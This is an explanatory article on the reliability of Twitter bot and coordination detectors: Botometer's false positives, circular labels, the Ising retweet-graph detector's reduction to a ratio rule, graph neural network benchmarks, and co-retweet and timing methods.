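- In one widely used collection, a single yes/no question classified 98 per cent of accounts correctly. One such question was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts had come from a project about natural disasters.
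- In another, asking whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82 per cent accuracy, five points below the best published model. The creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.
- In a third, the creators had identified bots by suspicious timing in their retweets. A detector trained on these labels learns to find accounts with that timing, whether or not software runs them.

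The neural network in the Italian study was trained partly on the "earthquake" collection. It used profile information such as follower and tweet counts, so the word "earthquake" could not affect its classifications. But people who tweet about an earthquake are poor examples of how a newspaper or a party leader uses Twitter.

Hays and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on all but one collection would work on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of people classified correctly, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was between 0.52 and 0.62 for seven of the ten collections and between 0.77 and 0.84 for the other three. Those three, however, shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

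Their detector used at most four counts per account: followers, accounts followed, tweets, and lists that included the account. A tool with more information might do better, but the team got much the same results when it trained on one collection and tested on another with every feature the two had in common.

### How many of the flagged accounts are people

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts that were mostly known to be human or automated. They used the accounts of American and German politicians, openly automated accounts, and a collection that Botometer's developers had labelled, and recorded the scores daily for three months in 2019. Botometer's AUC was 0.85 overall, 0.93 for telling bots from American politicians, and 0.77 for telling them from German politicians.

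They then reweighted the accounts so that 15 per cent were bots, an earlier estimate for Twitter as a whole, and counted every account scoring above 0.76 as a bot. Only 59 per cent of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 80 per cent of the bots. With German politicians as the human accounts, only 24 per cent of the flagged accounts were bots. Scores also changed over time, and within three months 27 per cent of the openly automated accounts had scored both above and below the threshold.

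Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, repeated the method of an earlier study, which had reported that 9.9 per cent of the followers of German parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same Botometer threshold of 0.76 in May 2019, they found 51.8 per cent. They then took 109 of the 270,572 flagged accounts at regular intervals from the list and read their posts. None was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and new accounts with a single tweet reliably got very high scores.

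They also obtained the list of accounts that another team had counted as bots in a study of vaccine tweets. Of the 121 they could inspect, 116 belonged to people or organisations, many of them doctors or researchers, and showed no sign of automation. The other five used some automation, but not to spread criticism of vaccines. At least two accounts were in the study only because the word "vaccinations" appeared in an appeal they had shared for a blood donor for a sick dog.

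Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best estimate for the number of bots among the party followers is zero. That is a reasonable best estimate, but a sample of 109 is too small to rule out bots. If 2.7 per cent of the flagged accounts, or some 7,000, had been bots, a random sample of this size would still have contained none about one time in twenty. They also had to judge accounts from visible traces, so they would have missed a bot that imitated a person well enough.

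Hand labelling can fail badly in the other direction. Beskow and Carley labelled 200 randomly chosen accounts from the Covid-19 debate by hand and used them to test several detectors. At a threshold of 0.5, Botometer found only 6 per cent of the accounts labelled as bots. But the accuracy, precision and recall they published are consistent only if the labellers had marked about 84 per cent of the 200 accounts as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil report that a different team checked 500 random accounts from the pandemic debate about masks and found no bots. The share of bots can hardly differ that much between the two debates, so the two teams must have had very different ideas of what a bot looks like.

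These disagreements make comparisons between events unreliable. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, a study of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, reports more bot activity than in the Catalan referendum and suggests that bots may be becoming more common. But in Beskow and Carley's data, the share of accounts counted as bots on a given day could range from about 25 to 48 per cent, depending on the tool and threshold.

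The Catalan study's detector also recognised 99 per cent of bots in its test data but mistook 12 per cent of people for bots. If the same rates held in Catalonia, more than a quarter of the flagged accounts would have been people. The researchers looked through random samples of the labels, but error rates tend to be higher on new data than on test data.

### How the detectors' makers respond

Botometer's developers warned against some of these uses. Their website said that choosing a threshold and calling every account above it a bot was tempting, but probably not the best way to interpret the score. They had also cautioned that their first published accuracy figures would overestimate later performance, because the training data were old. Many of the errors therefore came from researchers who treated a score as a definite classification.

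The developers also objected that some of the German politicians might have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one possible case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted during the period.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree that the new version of Botometer released in 2020 performed better and that the tool can still be useful, but they think its problems with other languages and changing scores remained. Retraining can also improve a tool's results on some accounts without making it more reliable on others. Botometer rated 47 per cent of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4 per cent in May 2019. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of people.

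The guide *Social Bots* (2023) recommends Botometer as one of the best tools, but advises researchers who need high accuracy to label a batch of accounts from their own debate and train a detector on those. This accounts for differences between debates, but the circularity remains if the labellers again use retweeting as a clue. A study of retweet patterns therefore needs labels based on something else, such as the software an account posts from.

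### What a small error rate does to the graph

Suppose again that a debate has 100,000 accounts, of which 1 per cent are bots, but that the detector now correctly flags 80 per cent of the bots and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the people:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| People | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 14 per cent of the flagged accounts are bots, so the group's average mostly reflects how people behave. If retweets make up 90 per cent of a bot's posts and 30 per cent of a person's, and all accounts post equally often, the average is 38 per cent for the flagged accounts and 30 per cent for the rest. The difference between bots and people is 60 percentage points, but the difference between flagged and unflagged accounts is only eight.

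Labelling errors distort measures of mixing more, because the detector can mislabel the account at either end of an edge. In a hypothetical extreme case, bots retweet only bots, people retweet only people, and everyone retweets equally often. If the errors are random, flagged accounts appear to direct 15 per cent of their retweets to other flagged accounts, and unflagged accounts appear to direct 5 per cent of theirs to flagged accounts, which a researcher would read as mild homophily. With correct labels, the figures would be 100 per cent and zero.

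Random errors like these can only weaken a pattern, but real errors are seldom random. A detector that mislabels frequent retweeters as bots may make bots look more like amplifiers than they are, and one that mislabels newspapers as bots will make bots look popular.

If a researcher knows the error rates, a simple correction gives the true share of bots:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

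Sensitivity is the share of bots that the detector flags. In the example, the formula gives (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1 per cent, which is correct. But if the researcher assumes a false positive rate of 4.5 per cent, the estimate is 1.7 per cent, and at 5.5 per cent it is 0.3 per cent. An uncertainty of half a percentage point either way therefore produces estimates that differ by a factor of five. To measure a false positive rate of 5 per cent that precisely, a researcher would have to test the detector on more than 7,000 accounts known to belong to people in the same debate.

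## Detecting bots from the retweet graph alone

Botometer and similar tools need an account's profile and recent posts. Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman built a detector that needs only the retweet graph, so it works in any language and without downloading timelines. They meant it to find all the bots in a debate jointly, because identifying one coordinated account may help identify others. With the constants they published, however, the detector classifies each account separately, by comparing the retweets the account makes with those it receives.

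### Hidden labels and link energies

Every account i has a hidden label Δᵢ, which is 1 for a bot and 0 for a person. The detector looks for the most probable set of labels, using a formula from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each atom in a magnet points up or down, neighbouring atoms influence each other, and arrangements with low energy are the most probable. For a retweet graph:

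probability of a set of labels ∝ e^(−E)

E is the total energy, the sum of a "link energy" for each edge. The formula can also include a "node energy" for each account, which could express prior suspicion that the account is a bot, but the team set it to zero. The model therefore assigns an account without edges a 50 per cent probability of being a bot.

If account i retweeted account j, the link energy is λ × ψᵢⱼ. The weight ψᵢⱼ determines how much the edge counts, and λ is one of four constants, depending on the two labels. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues use these values in the expanded version of the paper:

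| Retweeter | Account retweeted | Constant | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Person | λ₁₀ | 0.44 |
| Person | Person | λ₀₀ | 0.61 |
| Bot | Bot | λ₁₁ | 0.83 |
| Person | Bot | λ₀₁ | 1 |

A lower value makes a combination more probable, so the order reflects the team's assumption that bots mostly retweet people and that people rarely retweet bots.

### How much an edge counts

The weight of an edge is

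ψᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / (1 + exp(α_out / zᵢ + α_in / zⱼ − 2))

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i retweeted j, zᵢ is the number of retweets i made in total, and zⱼ is the number j received. Both papers call zᵢ and zⱼ degrees, but they count retweets, so they are out-strength and in-strength in the terms used for the five-account graph. The thresholds α_out and α_in mark the point at which a count becomes unusual. The team set both to 100, except in the 2016 Black Lives Matter data, where α_in was 1,000.

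Suppose that in a busier debate Dan makes 100 retweets, five of them of Ana, and Ana receives 100. The exponent is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the weight is 5 / (1 + 1) = 2.5. If this were the only edge, the four combinations of labels would have these probabilities:

| Dan | Ana | Energy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Person | 0.44 × 2.5 = 1.10 | 43.9% |
| Person | Person | 0.61 × 2.5 = 1.53 | 28.7% |
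| Bot | Bot | 0.83 × 2.5 = 2.08 | 16.6% |
| Person | Bot | 1 × 2.5 = 2.50 | 10.8% |

Dan is a bot in the first and third rows, so his bot probability is about 0.60. Ana's is about 0.27. The single edge raised Dan's probability and lowered Ana's.

The weight is close to zero when either count is small. In the original five-account graph, Dan made nine retweets and Ana received 11, so the weight of his edge to her is less than one ten-millionth, and his bot probability stays at 0.50. This explains why most accounts in the Trump impeachment data scored near 0.5 when Rossetti and Zaman ran the algorithm. For the same reason, the detector cannot find the thousand hired accounts that each retweet a candidate once.

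Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues describe informative edges as those with a popular target "or" a suspiciously active retweeter, but their formula requires both. Suppose a bot makes thousands of retweets, including ten of an obscure client whom nobody else retweets. The correction for low counts reduces the weight of each of those ten to about 1/3,000 of what it would otherwise be.

### Finding the most probable labels

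A debate with 100 accounts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, too many to check one by one, and no fast method is known for the general problem. A shortcut exists if the constants satisfy a condition called submodularity:

λ₀₀ + λ₁₁ ≤ λ₀₁ + λ₁₀

The problem then becomes finding a minimum cut. The team builds a second graph with two extra nodes, a source and a sink, and links every account to both. It also links any two accounts that have an edge in the retweet graph. Each link has a weight, and the task is to separate the source from the sink by cutting the set of links with the lowest total weight. Every account must lose its link either to the source, which labels it a person, or to the sink, which labels it a bot. If two linked accounts end up on different sides, the link between them must also be cut, which adds to the total weight, so the label of one account could affect the label of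 another.

The costs cannot be negative, which adds the condition 2λ₀₀ + λ₁₀ ≥ 1. Many values still satisfy these conditions. To make a bot retweeting a person stand out from the other three combinations, the team made λ₁₀ as low as possible by turning the submodularity condition into an equality. The remaining choices for λ₀₀ and λ₁₁ form a triangle, and the team used the values at its centre.

### Why the cut splits into separate decisions

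Neither version of the paper mentions what this equality does to the detector, but it follows from a few lines of algebra. The energy of an edge from i to j can be written as

ψᵢⱼ × [λ₀₀ + (λ₁₀ − λ₀₀)Δᵢ + (λ₀₁ − λ₀₀)Δⱼ + (λ₀₀ + λ₁₁ − λ₁₀ − λ₀₁)ΔᵢΔⱼ]

Only the last term contains both labels, so it is the only one through which they can influence each other. With the published constants, its coefficient is 0.61 + 0.83 − 0.44 − 1 = 0, which leaves

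ψᵢⱼ × (0.61 − 0.17Δᵢ + 0.39Δⱼ)

In the second graph, the capacity of every link between two accounts is also zero. Finding the minimum cut therefore means deciding separately for each account whether to cut its link to the source or its link to the sink.

Let G be the total weight of the retweets an account gives, and R the total weight of those it receives. Labelling the account a bot changes the energy by 0.39R − 0.17G. The detector labels it a bot if this is negative:

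R < (0.17 / 0.39) × G ≈ 0.44 × G

An account is classified as a bot if its weighted retweets received are below about 0.44 times its weighted retweets given. λ₁₀ is also 0.44, but only by coincidence. Without rounding, the centre of the triangle gives a ratio of 3/7, or about 0.43. The constants in the earlier version, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, satisfy the same equality and give a ratio of 0.5.

The probability that an account is a bot is likewise

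1 / (1 + exp(0.39R − 0.17G))

and contains nobody else's label. If an investigator proved that Ana was a bot, Dan's probability would not move. At these settings the method is a degree-ratio rule, with retweets weighted by how active the retweeter is and how popular the target is. It does not detect bots jointly.

Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues could not have found this in their robustness tests, because they tried values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for λ₀₀ and λ₁₁ but kept the equality throughout. The tests therefore varied the ratio only between 0.5 and 1. The results were fairly stable, which is useful to know about a ratio rule but is not evidence about joint detection.

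### Why a minimum cut cannot express heterophily

Choosing other constants would not rescue the original idea. The submodularity condition can be rearranged as

λ₀₁ − λ₁₁ ≥ λ₀₀ − λ₁₀

The left side is how much more suspicious an account looks after retweeting a bot, and the right side is the same measure for retweeting a person. The condition requires retweeting a bot to be at least as incriminating as retweeting a person. If bots retweeted people at a higher rate than accounts in general do, retweeting a person should be more incriminating. A minimum cut can therefore represent homophily or no preference, but not heterophily measured against that baseline. The team pushed λ₁₀ down to its limit, which produced a model with no preference.

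The detector's accuracy is therefore not evidence that bots are heterophilous. The detector could work equally well if bots and people split their retweets between bots and people in the same proportions, as long as bots gave many retweets and received few.

### What the rule does to busy people

Consider someone who retweets only very popular accounts and receives no retweets, as most people in a debate do. With both thresholds at 100, the formula gives:

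| Retweets made | Bot probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.99 |
| 100 | above 0.9999 |

The 2015 Black Lives Matter collection covers a year, so a person who retweeted about the movement once a week and was never retweeted would score 0.99. The scores are useful for ranking accounts, but they should not be read as the probability that an account is a bot.

The cut can be even harsher when R is zero, because it then labels the account a bot for any positive G, however small. In exact arithmetic, this would apply to most accounts in debates such as Charlottesville, since they retweet but are never retweeted. The published shares of bots are much lower: 0.5 per cent in the American debate data, 5.6 per cent for Brexit and 12 per cent for the French yellow-vest protests. This is presumably because the software treated negligible weights as ties.

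Even so, some of the accounts it labelled as bots were not very active. Half of the supposed bots that opposed the yellow vests posted 18 or fewer tweets in about three months of data, or at most about one every five days. Such an account would not look suspicious from its tweet volume alone, but the rule can still flag it for giving more retweets than it receives.

### Results for the six events

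Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman compared the detector with BotOrNot, the earlier name of Botometer, which used about 1,200 features of an account's profile, posts and contacts. They give these AUCs and running times:

| Event | AUC, Ising detector | AUC, BotOrNot | Time, Ising detector | Time, BotOrNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizzagate | 0.91 | 0.81 | 5 minutes | 7 days |
| Black Lives Matter 2015 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 10 minutes | 10 days |
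| US presidential debate | 0.83 | 0.82 | 20 minutes | 12 days |
| Macron Leaks | 0.84 | 0.72 | 5 minutes | 6 days |
| Hungarian election | 0.83 | 0.71 | 5 minutes | 8 days |
| Black Lives Matter 2016 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 4 hours | 22 days |

The BotOrNot times assume that accounts are scored one after another, at 3.5 seconds each. They include the wait for BotOrNot's server, so they overstate the computing time. But a researcher scoring all the accounts in a debate still had to wait, so the graph method's speed is an advantage. The method could be even faster if it classified each account separately, because adding up each account's weights takes one pass through the edges and needs no minimum cut.

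The Ising detector had a higher AUC than BotOrNot in five of the six events, by 0.07 or more in four of them. However, each AUC was calculated with only 19 to 30 bots. For Pizzagate, which had 23, the usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.04. The difference of 0.01 in the American debate is meaningless, and BotOrNot's lead of 0.06 in 2015 could also be chance. Together, the other four results make a reasonable case that the Ising detector ranked these particular accounts better.

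The team suggests that the 2015 result may have been poor because coordinated campaigns were rarer then or because bots behaved differently. Another possible explanation is that the labellers mainly judged what an account was doing in 2018, three years after the retweets. But the gap was still two years for the 2016 data, where the AUC was 0.91, so the delay can't fully explain the 2015 result.

BotOrNot may also have been at an unusual disadvantage. The earlier version of the paper attributes some of BotOrNot's errors to labelling news accounts such as CNN, Newsweek and the New York Times as bots. A footnote adds that an update in May 2018 seemed to have fixed this. The expanded version reports the same AUCs, so the comparison probably uses BotOrNot from before the update.

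Combining the two methods did not always help. When Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues used BotOrNot's scores as node energies, the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.76 for the 2015 data and from 0.83 to 0.87 for Hungary. For the 2016 Black Lives Matter data it fell from 0.91 to 0.67, well below what either method achieved alone. They do not explain this drop.

### Who was in the test

The accounts in the test were not typical of those in the debates. Half of the roughly 300 hand-labelled accounts per event came from the most retweeted accounts and half from the most active retweeters. The team then added every Twitter-verified user, between one and two thousand per event, and counted them all as people.

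This test strongly favours a rule that compares retweets given with retweets received. One pool contains accounts that receive many retweets, and the other contains accounts that give many. Most verified users at the time were public figures, journalists or organisations, which tend to receive retweets. The labellers also treated heavy retweeting as a sign of a bot, so the labels are partly based on the pattern that the detector measures.

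It is unclear whether retweet counts alone would have scored as well, because the team did not publish a ranking of the same accounts by retweets made minus retweets received. A hypothetical version of the Pizzagate test shows that a very simple rule might be enough. Suppose that all 23 bots came from the pool of most active retweeters, and that none of 1,000 verified users did. A yes/no rule that checks only whether an account is in that pool would then have an AUC of 0.95. If a tenth of the verified users were also in the pool, the AUC would be 0.91, the same as the Ising detector's. Without the verified users, the same rule would score 0.77 on the hand-labelled accounts.

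These assumptions favour the simple rule, since some bots may have been in the other pool. But the calculation shows that counting alone is enough to reach an AUC of 0.91 on this test, and that the verified accounts can raise the score a lot.

They also make the false positive rate look lower than it would be among active retweeters, the people who matter most. According to Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues, the detector found more than 60 per cent of the bots while wrongly flagging about 5 per cent of the people. In the invented Pizzagate test, 5 per cent of the people is 64 accounts. If all 64 were among the 129 people in the pool of active retweeters, the detector would be flagging about half of that group. A harder and more useful test would include only active retweeters, some automated and some not, with labels that do not depend on retweeting.

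### How a bot could pass

Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues explain that bots could evade their detector by posting original content and retweeting one another, which would make the algorithm more likely to classify them as human. They consider this behavior harder to automate than plain retweeting, but note that a bot could copy the text of someone else's tweet.

The ratio gives a rough idea of how much mutual retweeting this would take. Suppose a group of equally active bots share their internal retweets evenly, outsiders never retweet them, and every retweet has the same weight. If each bot sends 44 per cent of its retweets to other members, it receives 0.44 times as many as it gives, which is just enough for the detector to label it a person. The group can use the other 56 per cent to retweet its client. The operator no longer needs to copy posts, because language models can write them.

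To counter copying, the team suggests looking for tweets with similar text posted close together, and treating each copy as a retweet of the original. Retweets of the copies would then no longer count in the bots' favour. This might work against copied text, but it would be much less useful against bots that write a new post each time.

### Graph neural networks

Most recent graph-based detectors use a graph neural network. Each account starts with a list of numbers that describe its profile and posts. The network updates each account's numbers by mixing in those of linked accounts, usually several times, and learns from labelled examples which results indicate a bot.

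Simple methods that average an account's numbers with those of the accounts linked to it suit graphs in which bots mostly link to bots. If a bot with a suspicion value of 0.9 is linked to four people with values of 0.1, averaging all five gives 0.26, so the bot now looks much like a person. Designers who expect bots to link to people therefore try to preserve each account's own numbers.

BotHP, a 2025 detector by He and colleagues, does this by running two networks side by side. One mixes each account's numbers with its neighbours', the other ignores the graph, and the detector learns how much weight to give each. Before it is given any labels, it trains by reconstructing hidden information about accounts and looking for clusters of similar accounts, which may be far apart in the graph.

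Liu and colleagues, also in 2025, treat the numbers as a signal that varies across the graph. The signal changes slowly (a low frequency) where linked accounts are alike and abruptly (a high frequency) where they differ. Frequencies run from 0 to 2. Their detector, HW-GNN, concentrates on frequencies near 2 × (1 − h), where h is the share of edges that join accounts with the same label. This value is 0.2 if 90 per cent of edges join such accounts and 1.4 if only 30 per cent do.

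The designs help a little. On TwiBot-20, a benchmark of 229,580 Twitter accounts of which 11,826 have labels, BotHP classified 87.7 per cent of the test accounts correctly, compared with 83.5 per cent for a basic graph network. BotHP's accuracy fell by 0.9 points without the part that ignores the graph, which is meant to deal with heterophily, and by 2.1 points without the part that uses the graph.

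HW-GNN's performance depends heavily on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged accounts that are bots with the share of bots that the detector flags. A perfect score is 100. HW-GNN scored 91.5 on TwiBot-20, but only 62.0 on TwiBot-22, a larger benchmark with about a million accounts. A neural network that ignored the graph scored 81.7 and 53.8. HW-GNN therefore led by eight to ten points, but part of that lead comes from features of its design other than its use of the graph. Without the component that adjusts to homophily, HW-GNN lost 2.1 points on TwiBot-20 and about 1.5 on TwiBot-22.

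### Do these detectors need the graph?

Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, provide a more sceptical comparison. They tested several graph networks against LightGBM, a standard method that combines many small decision trees and in this case did not use the graph. Their own detector, CSC, combines separate scores for an account's links, profile, text and behaviour. They report these AUCs:

| Detector | Uses the graph | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 | MGStBot-large |
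|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | No | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| BotRGCN | Yes | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| RGT | Yes | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BotSCL, designed for heterophily | Yes | not tested | 0.70 | not tested |
| CSC | Partly | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The graph seems to help a great deal on TwiBot-20 and not at all on the other two datasets. Even on TwiBot-20, the best version of CSC without the graph (0.933) slightly outperformed the best version with only the graph network (0.926). BotSCL, the one detector in the table designed for heterophily, did worst on TwiBot-22, but a single rerun of one detector does not show that designing for heterophily fails in general.

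Qian and colleagues found a good reason to keep the graph. In a balanced set of accounts, they replaced the text of selected bots with text written by people, as a crude imitation of what a language model could do. The F1 score of the text-only detector fell from 0.92 to 0.68, while the graph detector's score stayed stable. But they left the bots' links and profiles unchanged, and they acknowledge that an operator could disguise those at the same time.

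### What the benchmarks measure

Most of these results do not concern retweets. For example, He and colleagues built their graphs from follow links, which do not show who retweets whom, and Liu and colleagues used follow and mention links for both TwiBot benchmarks. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) describes HCGBot, a detector that adds implicit interactions to the follow links, so designers are aware that follow links leave out some interactions.

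*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the accounts in TwiBot-20 were sampled by spreading outwards through the network, to cover many subjects and types of bot. A researcher studying one election has accounts that share a subject and perhaps a week of activity. This difference also makes a detector's score on TwiBot-20 a poor guide to how well it would work on the election accounts.

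It is also unclear whether the benchmarks contain much heterophily. He and colleagues report that 53 per cent of the edges in TwiBot-20 join accounts with the same label, compared with 92 per cent in MGTAB, another benchmark. But bots make up 56 per cent of the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20, so random links between labelled accounts would join two of the same kind 51 per cent of the time. TwiBot-20 accounts therefore show almost no preference for linking to either their own kind or the other. In MGTAB, random links would join two of the same kind 61 per cent of the time, so its accounts are strongly homophilous. A detector that does well on both benchmarks can handle a lack of homophily, which is easier than handling bots that preferentially link to people.

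The labels also limit the results. BotHP scores 87.7 per cent on TwiBot-20, less than six points above what Hays and colleagues achieved on the same collection with a single question about verified accounts.

Scores also vary with the experimental setup. Liu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.43 on TwiBot-22 for RGT, one of the graph networks in the table, while Qian and colleagues report 0.57. This difference is larger than HW-GNN's entire gain over a network without the graph. The threshold matters as much. CSC's F1 score on TwiBot-22 was 0.59 with a threshold chosen on separate labelled accounts, but 0.44 when a threshold of 0.5 was applied to the same outputs.

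A researcher studying a new debate would need such labelled accounts to choose a threshold, and probably to retrain the detector as well. He et al. divided MGTAB into ten communities, trained detectors on one and tested them on the others. Accuracy fell markedly for ordinary graph networks. BotHP's average accuracy was 1.7 points higher than that of the network it was built on, though BotHP had also trained on all ten communities without labels. The ratio rule needs no labelled accounts, so a researcher could easily use it to list one-sided retweeters in a new debate, but would still have to find out which of them are bots.

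## From shared retweets to groups of accounts

A ratio rule classifies each account separately, so it cannot show that any of them work together. The edges of the retweet graph don't help much either, because accounts that only retweet have no edges between them. But accounts working for the same client would keep retweeting the same posts, and a researcher can look for that overlap.

This is the idea behind the co-retweet network, which Nizzoli and colleagues used for the British election. In the five-account graph, Dan and Eve have no edge between them, but both retweeted Ana, so a co-retweet network could link them. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, attribute the move towards such implicit links to the secrecy of influence campaigns. Organisers can avoid open ties between accounts, such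 as follows, but they can't easily avoid having the accounts do similar things.

The approach also avoids some of the problems with bot detection, because it needs no labelled bots and can pick up paid workers as well as scripts. But it relies on the assumption, made by Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, that authentic users are "somewhat independent of each other", so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. It is hard to decide how much similarity is surprising, since people who support the same candidate are not very independent to begin with.

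### Scoring a pair of accounts

Pacheco and colleagues set out a general procedure that many later studies have adopted. It starts from a table with a row for each account and a column for each post. Each cell contains the number of times the account retweeted the post, usually 0 or 1.

The next step reduces the importance of popular posts. If half the accounts in a debate retweeted the same joke, two accounts that both retweeted it have little in common. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a weighting that comes from text search, deals with this. One version of it is

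weight = (times the account retweeted the post) × ln(1 + N / n)

where N is the number of accounts in the table and n is the number that retweeted the post. In a debate with 1,000 accounts, a viral post that 500 of them retweeted has a weight of ln 3, or 1.10. An obscure post that only four retweeted has a weight of ln 251, or 5.53.

Each account now has a list of weights, one per post. The cosine similarity of accounts i and j compares their lists:

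similarity = Σ wᵢₚwⱼₚ / (√Σ wᵢₚ² × √Σ wⱼₚ²)

The sums run over all posts p. The result is 0 if the accounts retweeted none of the same posts and 1 if they retweeted the same posts in the same proportions.

Suppose that this debate has several viral posts, each with 500 retweeters, and many obscure ones with four each. The table compares pairs of accounts that made one or two retweets each:

| What the two accounts retweeted | Similarity without TF-IDF | Similarity with TF-IDF |
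|---|---|---|
| The same viral post, plus a different obscure post each | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| The same obscure post, plus a different viral post each | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| The same obscure post, plus a different obscure post each | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same viral post and nothing else | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the score is 1.10² / (1.10² + 5.53²), or 0.04. In the second, the shared post is the obscure one, so the numerator is 5.53² and the score is 0.96. Other versions of TF-IDF give slightly different scores. With ln(N / n), for example, the first pair scores 0.02.

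The third row shows a less well-known effect that matters just as much. Both pairs in the middle of the table share one obscure post, but their scores are 0.96 and 0.50, because cosine similarity depends on everything else the accounts retweeted. An operator could use this to hide a group of accounts by having each one also retweet many obscure posts that the others don't. Their similarity scores would fall, even though the accounts still share every post they were hired to promote.

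In the last row, TF-IDF makes no difference. Two people whose only retweet in the debate was of its most popular post have a similarity of 1. If all 500 retweeters of a viral post had retweeted nothing else, they would form almost 125,000 such pairs.

Researchers avoid this by setting a minimum level of activity. Pacheco and colleagues removed accounts with fewer than ten retweets. This is sensible, but it would also remove a thousand hired accounts that each retweeted a candidate once. The method can find hired accounts only if somebody uses them repeatedly and the collected data includes those jobs. A researcher who searched for tweets about the election would not see the same accounts promoting a casino and a pop singer.

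### From scores to groups

Nearly any two busy accounts in a debate will have at least one retweet in common, so the scores produce a dense network of mostly weak links. The researcher has to decide which links to keep.

Pacheco and colleagues applied the procedure to tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in Syria that was the target of a disinformation campaign with Russian sources. Their data covered 11,669 accounts between April 2018 and March 2019. They kept only the 0.5 per cent of links with the highest similarity, then identified the connected components, which are sets of accounts joined by chains of links. One of the groups they describe retweeted messages in favour of the White Helmets, and another retweeted messages against them.

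A percentage cut-off keeps five links in every thousand however many campaigns the data contain, so the most similar accounts in a debate without any coordination would also pass it. Pacheco and colleagues recognised that some links could arise by chance and suggested that future work compare them with randomly shuffled data.

They checked their groups by hand and found that a high share of the accounts were coordinated, whatever minimum number of retweets they required. They explain this by saying that all accounts with many retweets in common were suspicious in this context. But the method had selected accounts for having many retweets in common, so the check is circular in the same way as bot labels that treat heavy retweeting as a sign of automation. It also can't show how many coordinated accounts the method missed.

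A component can include two accounts that have nothing in common. If Dan is similar to Eve because of their retweets about hospitals, and Eve is similar to Cara because of their retweets about schools, all three end up in the same component, so one busy account can merge two campaigns. Community detection, which Nizzoli and colleagues used, can separate groups connected by only a few links. But as Iannucci and colleagues point out, it assigns every account to some community, including accounts whose similarity is low and accidental.

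### Ten seconds, one minute, one day

The scores described so far ignore time. Two accounts that retweet a post within a second of each other get the same similarity as two that retweet it a month apart. Many researchers therefore add a time limit, but they don't all apply it to the same interval.

Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer (2020), in *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation*, measured the delay between a post and its retweet in a larger set of White Helmets data, with over a million tweets by about 42,000 accounts. They linked a retweeter to an author if the retweeter had at least twice shared the author's posts within ten seconds of publication. The resulting rapid-retweet network again records who retweets whom, but only for these pairs.

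Most of the groups it produced had two or three accounts. The promoted accounts included RT Arabic, the Russian state broadcaster's Arabic service, but also Reuters and the Israeli television station Channel 13. Some of the fast retweeters shared unrelated news sites indiscriminately. The researchers concluded that the links did not justify suspecting that the promoted accounts controlled the promoters. They thought independent automated accounts were more likely relaying popular news to gain followers.

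This is what one would expect from a ten-second limit. Few people can notice, read and retweet a post that quickly, and hardly anyone does it repeatedly, so the rule is decent evidence of automation. It is much weaker evidence of coordination, because two strangers can each write a script that relays Reuters. The rule can also miss bought retweets. Those in the black-market study arrived 3.4 seconds apart, but a vendor could deliver such a burst hours after the original post.

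To catch such bursts, a researcher has to measure the time between different accounts' retweets. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* used a one-minute window. Its data were 27,546 tweets containing the term "ArsonEmergency", which people used as a hashtag to blame the fires on arson instead of climate change. Other researchers had reported that bots and trolls were boosting the hashtag, and the press had covered their findings.

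Bots that retweet a post at the same moment are all within a minute of one another, so they form a clique in the co-retweet network, a group in which every possible link is present. Even the bought retweets, at 3.4 seconds apart, would put about 18 accounts in the same minute. The 233 supporters of the arson story in the network formed hardly any cliques. Their links formed chains, in which one account retweeted a post, a second followed within a minute, and a third retweeted within a minute of the second but more than a minute after the first. The study interprets this as people seeing and sharing one another's retweets.

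Cliques did appear among the 103 accounts that opposed the arson story and among many of the 966 unaffiliated accounts. This may only mean that their posts were popular. When thousands of people see a post at about the same time, some will retweet it in the same minute by coincidence.

The lack of cliques is good evidence against a simple botnet, and Botometer rated only 20 of the 2,512 accounts tested as likely bots. But the researchers collected some of the tweets about a week after they were posted, and Twitter may have deleted some bots by then. A script that waited a random ten or twenty minutes before each retweet would not have formed cliques either.

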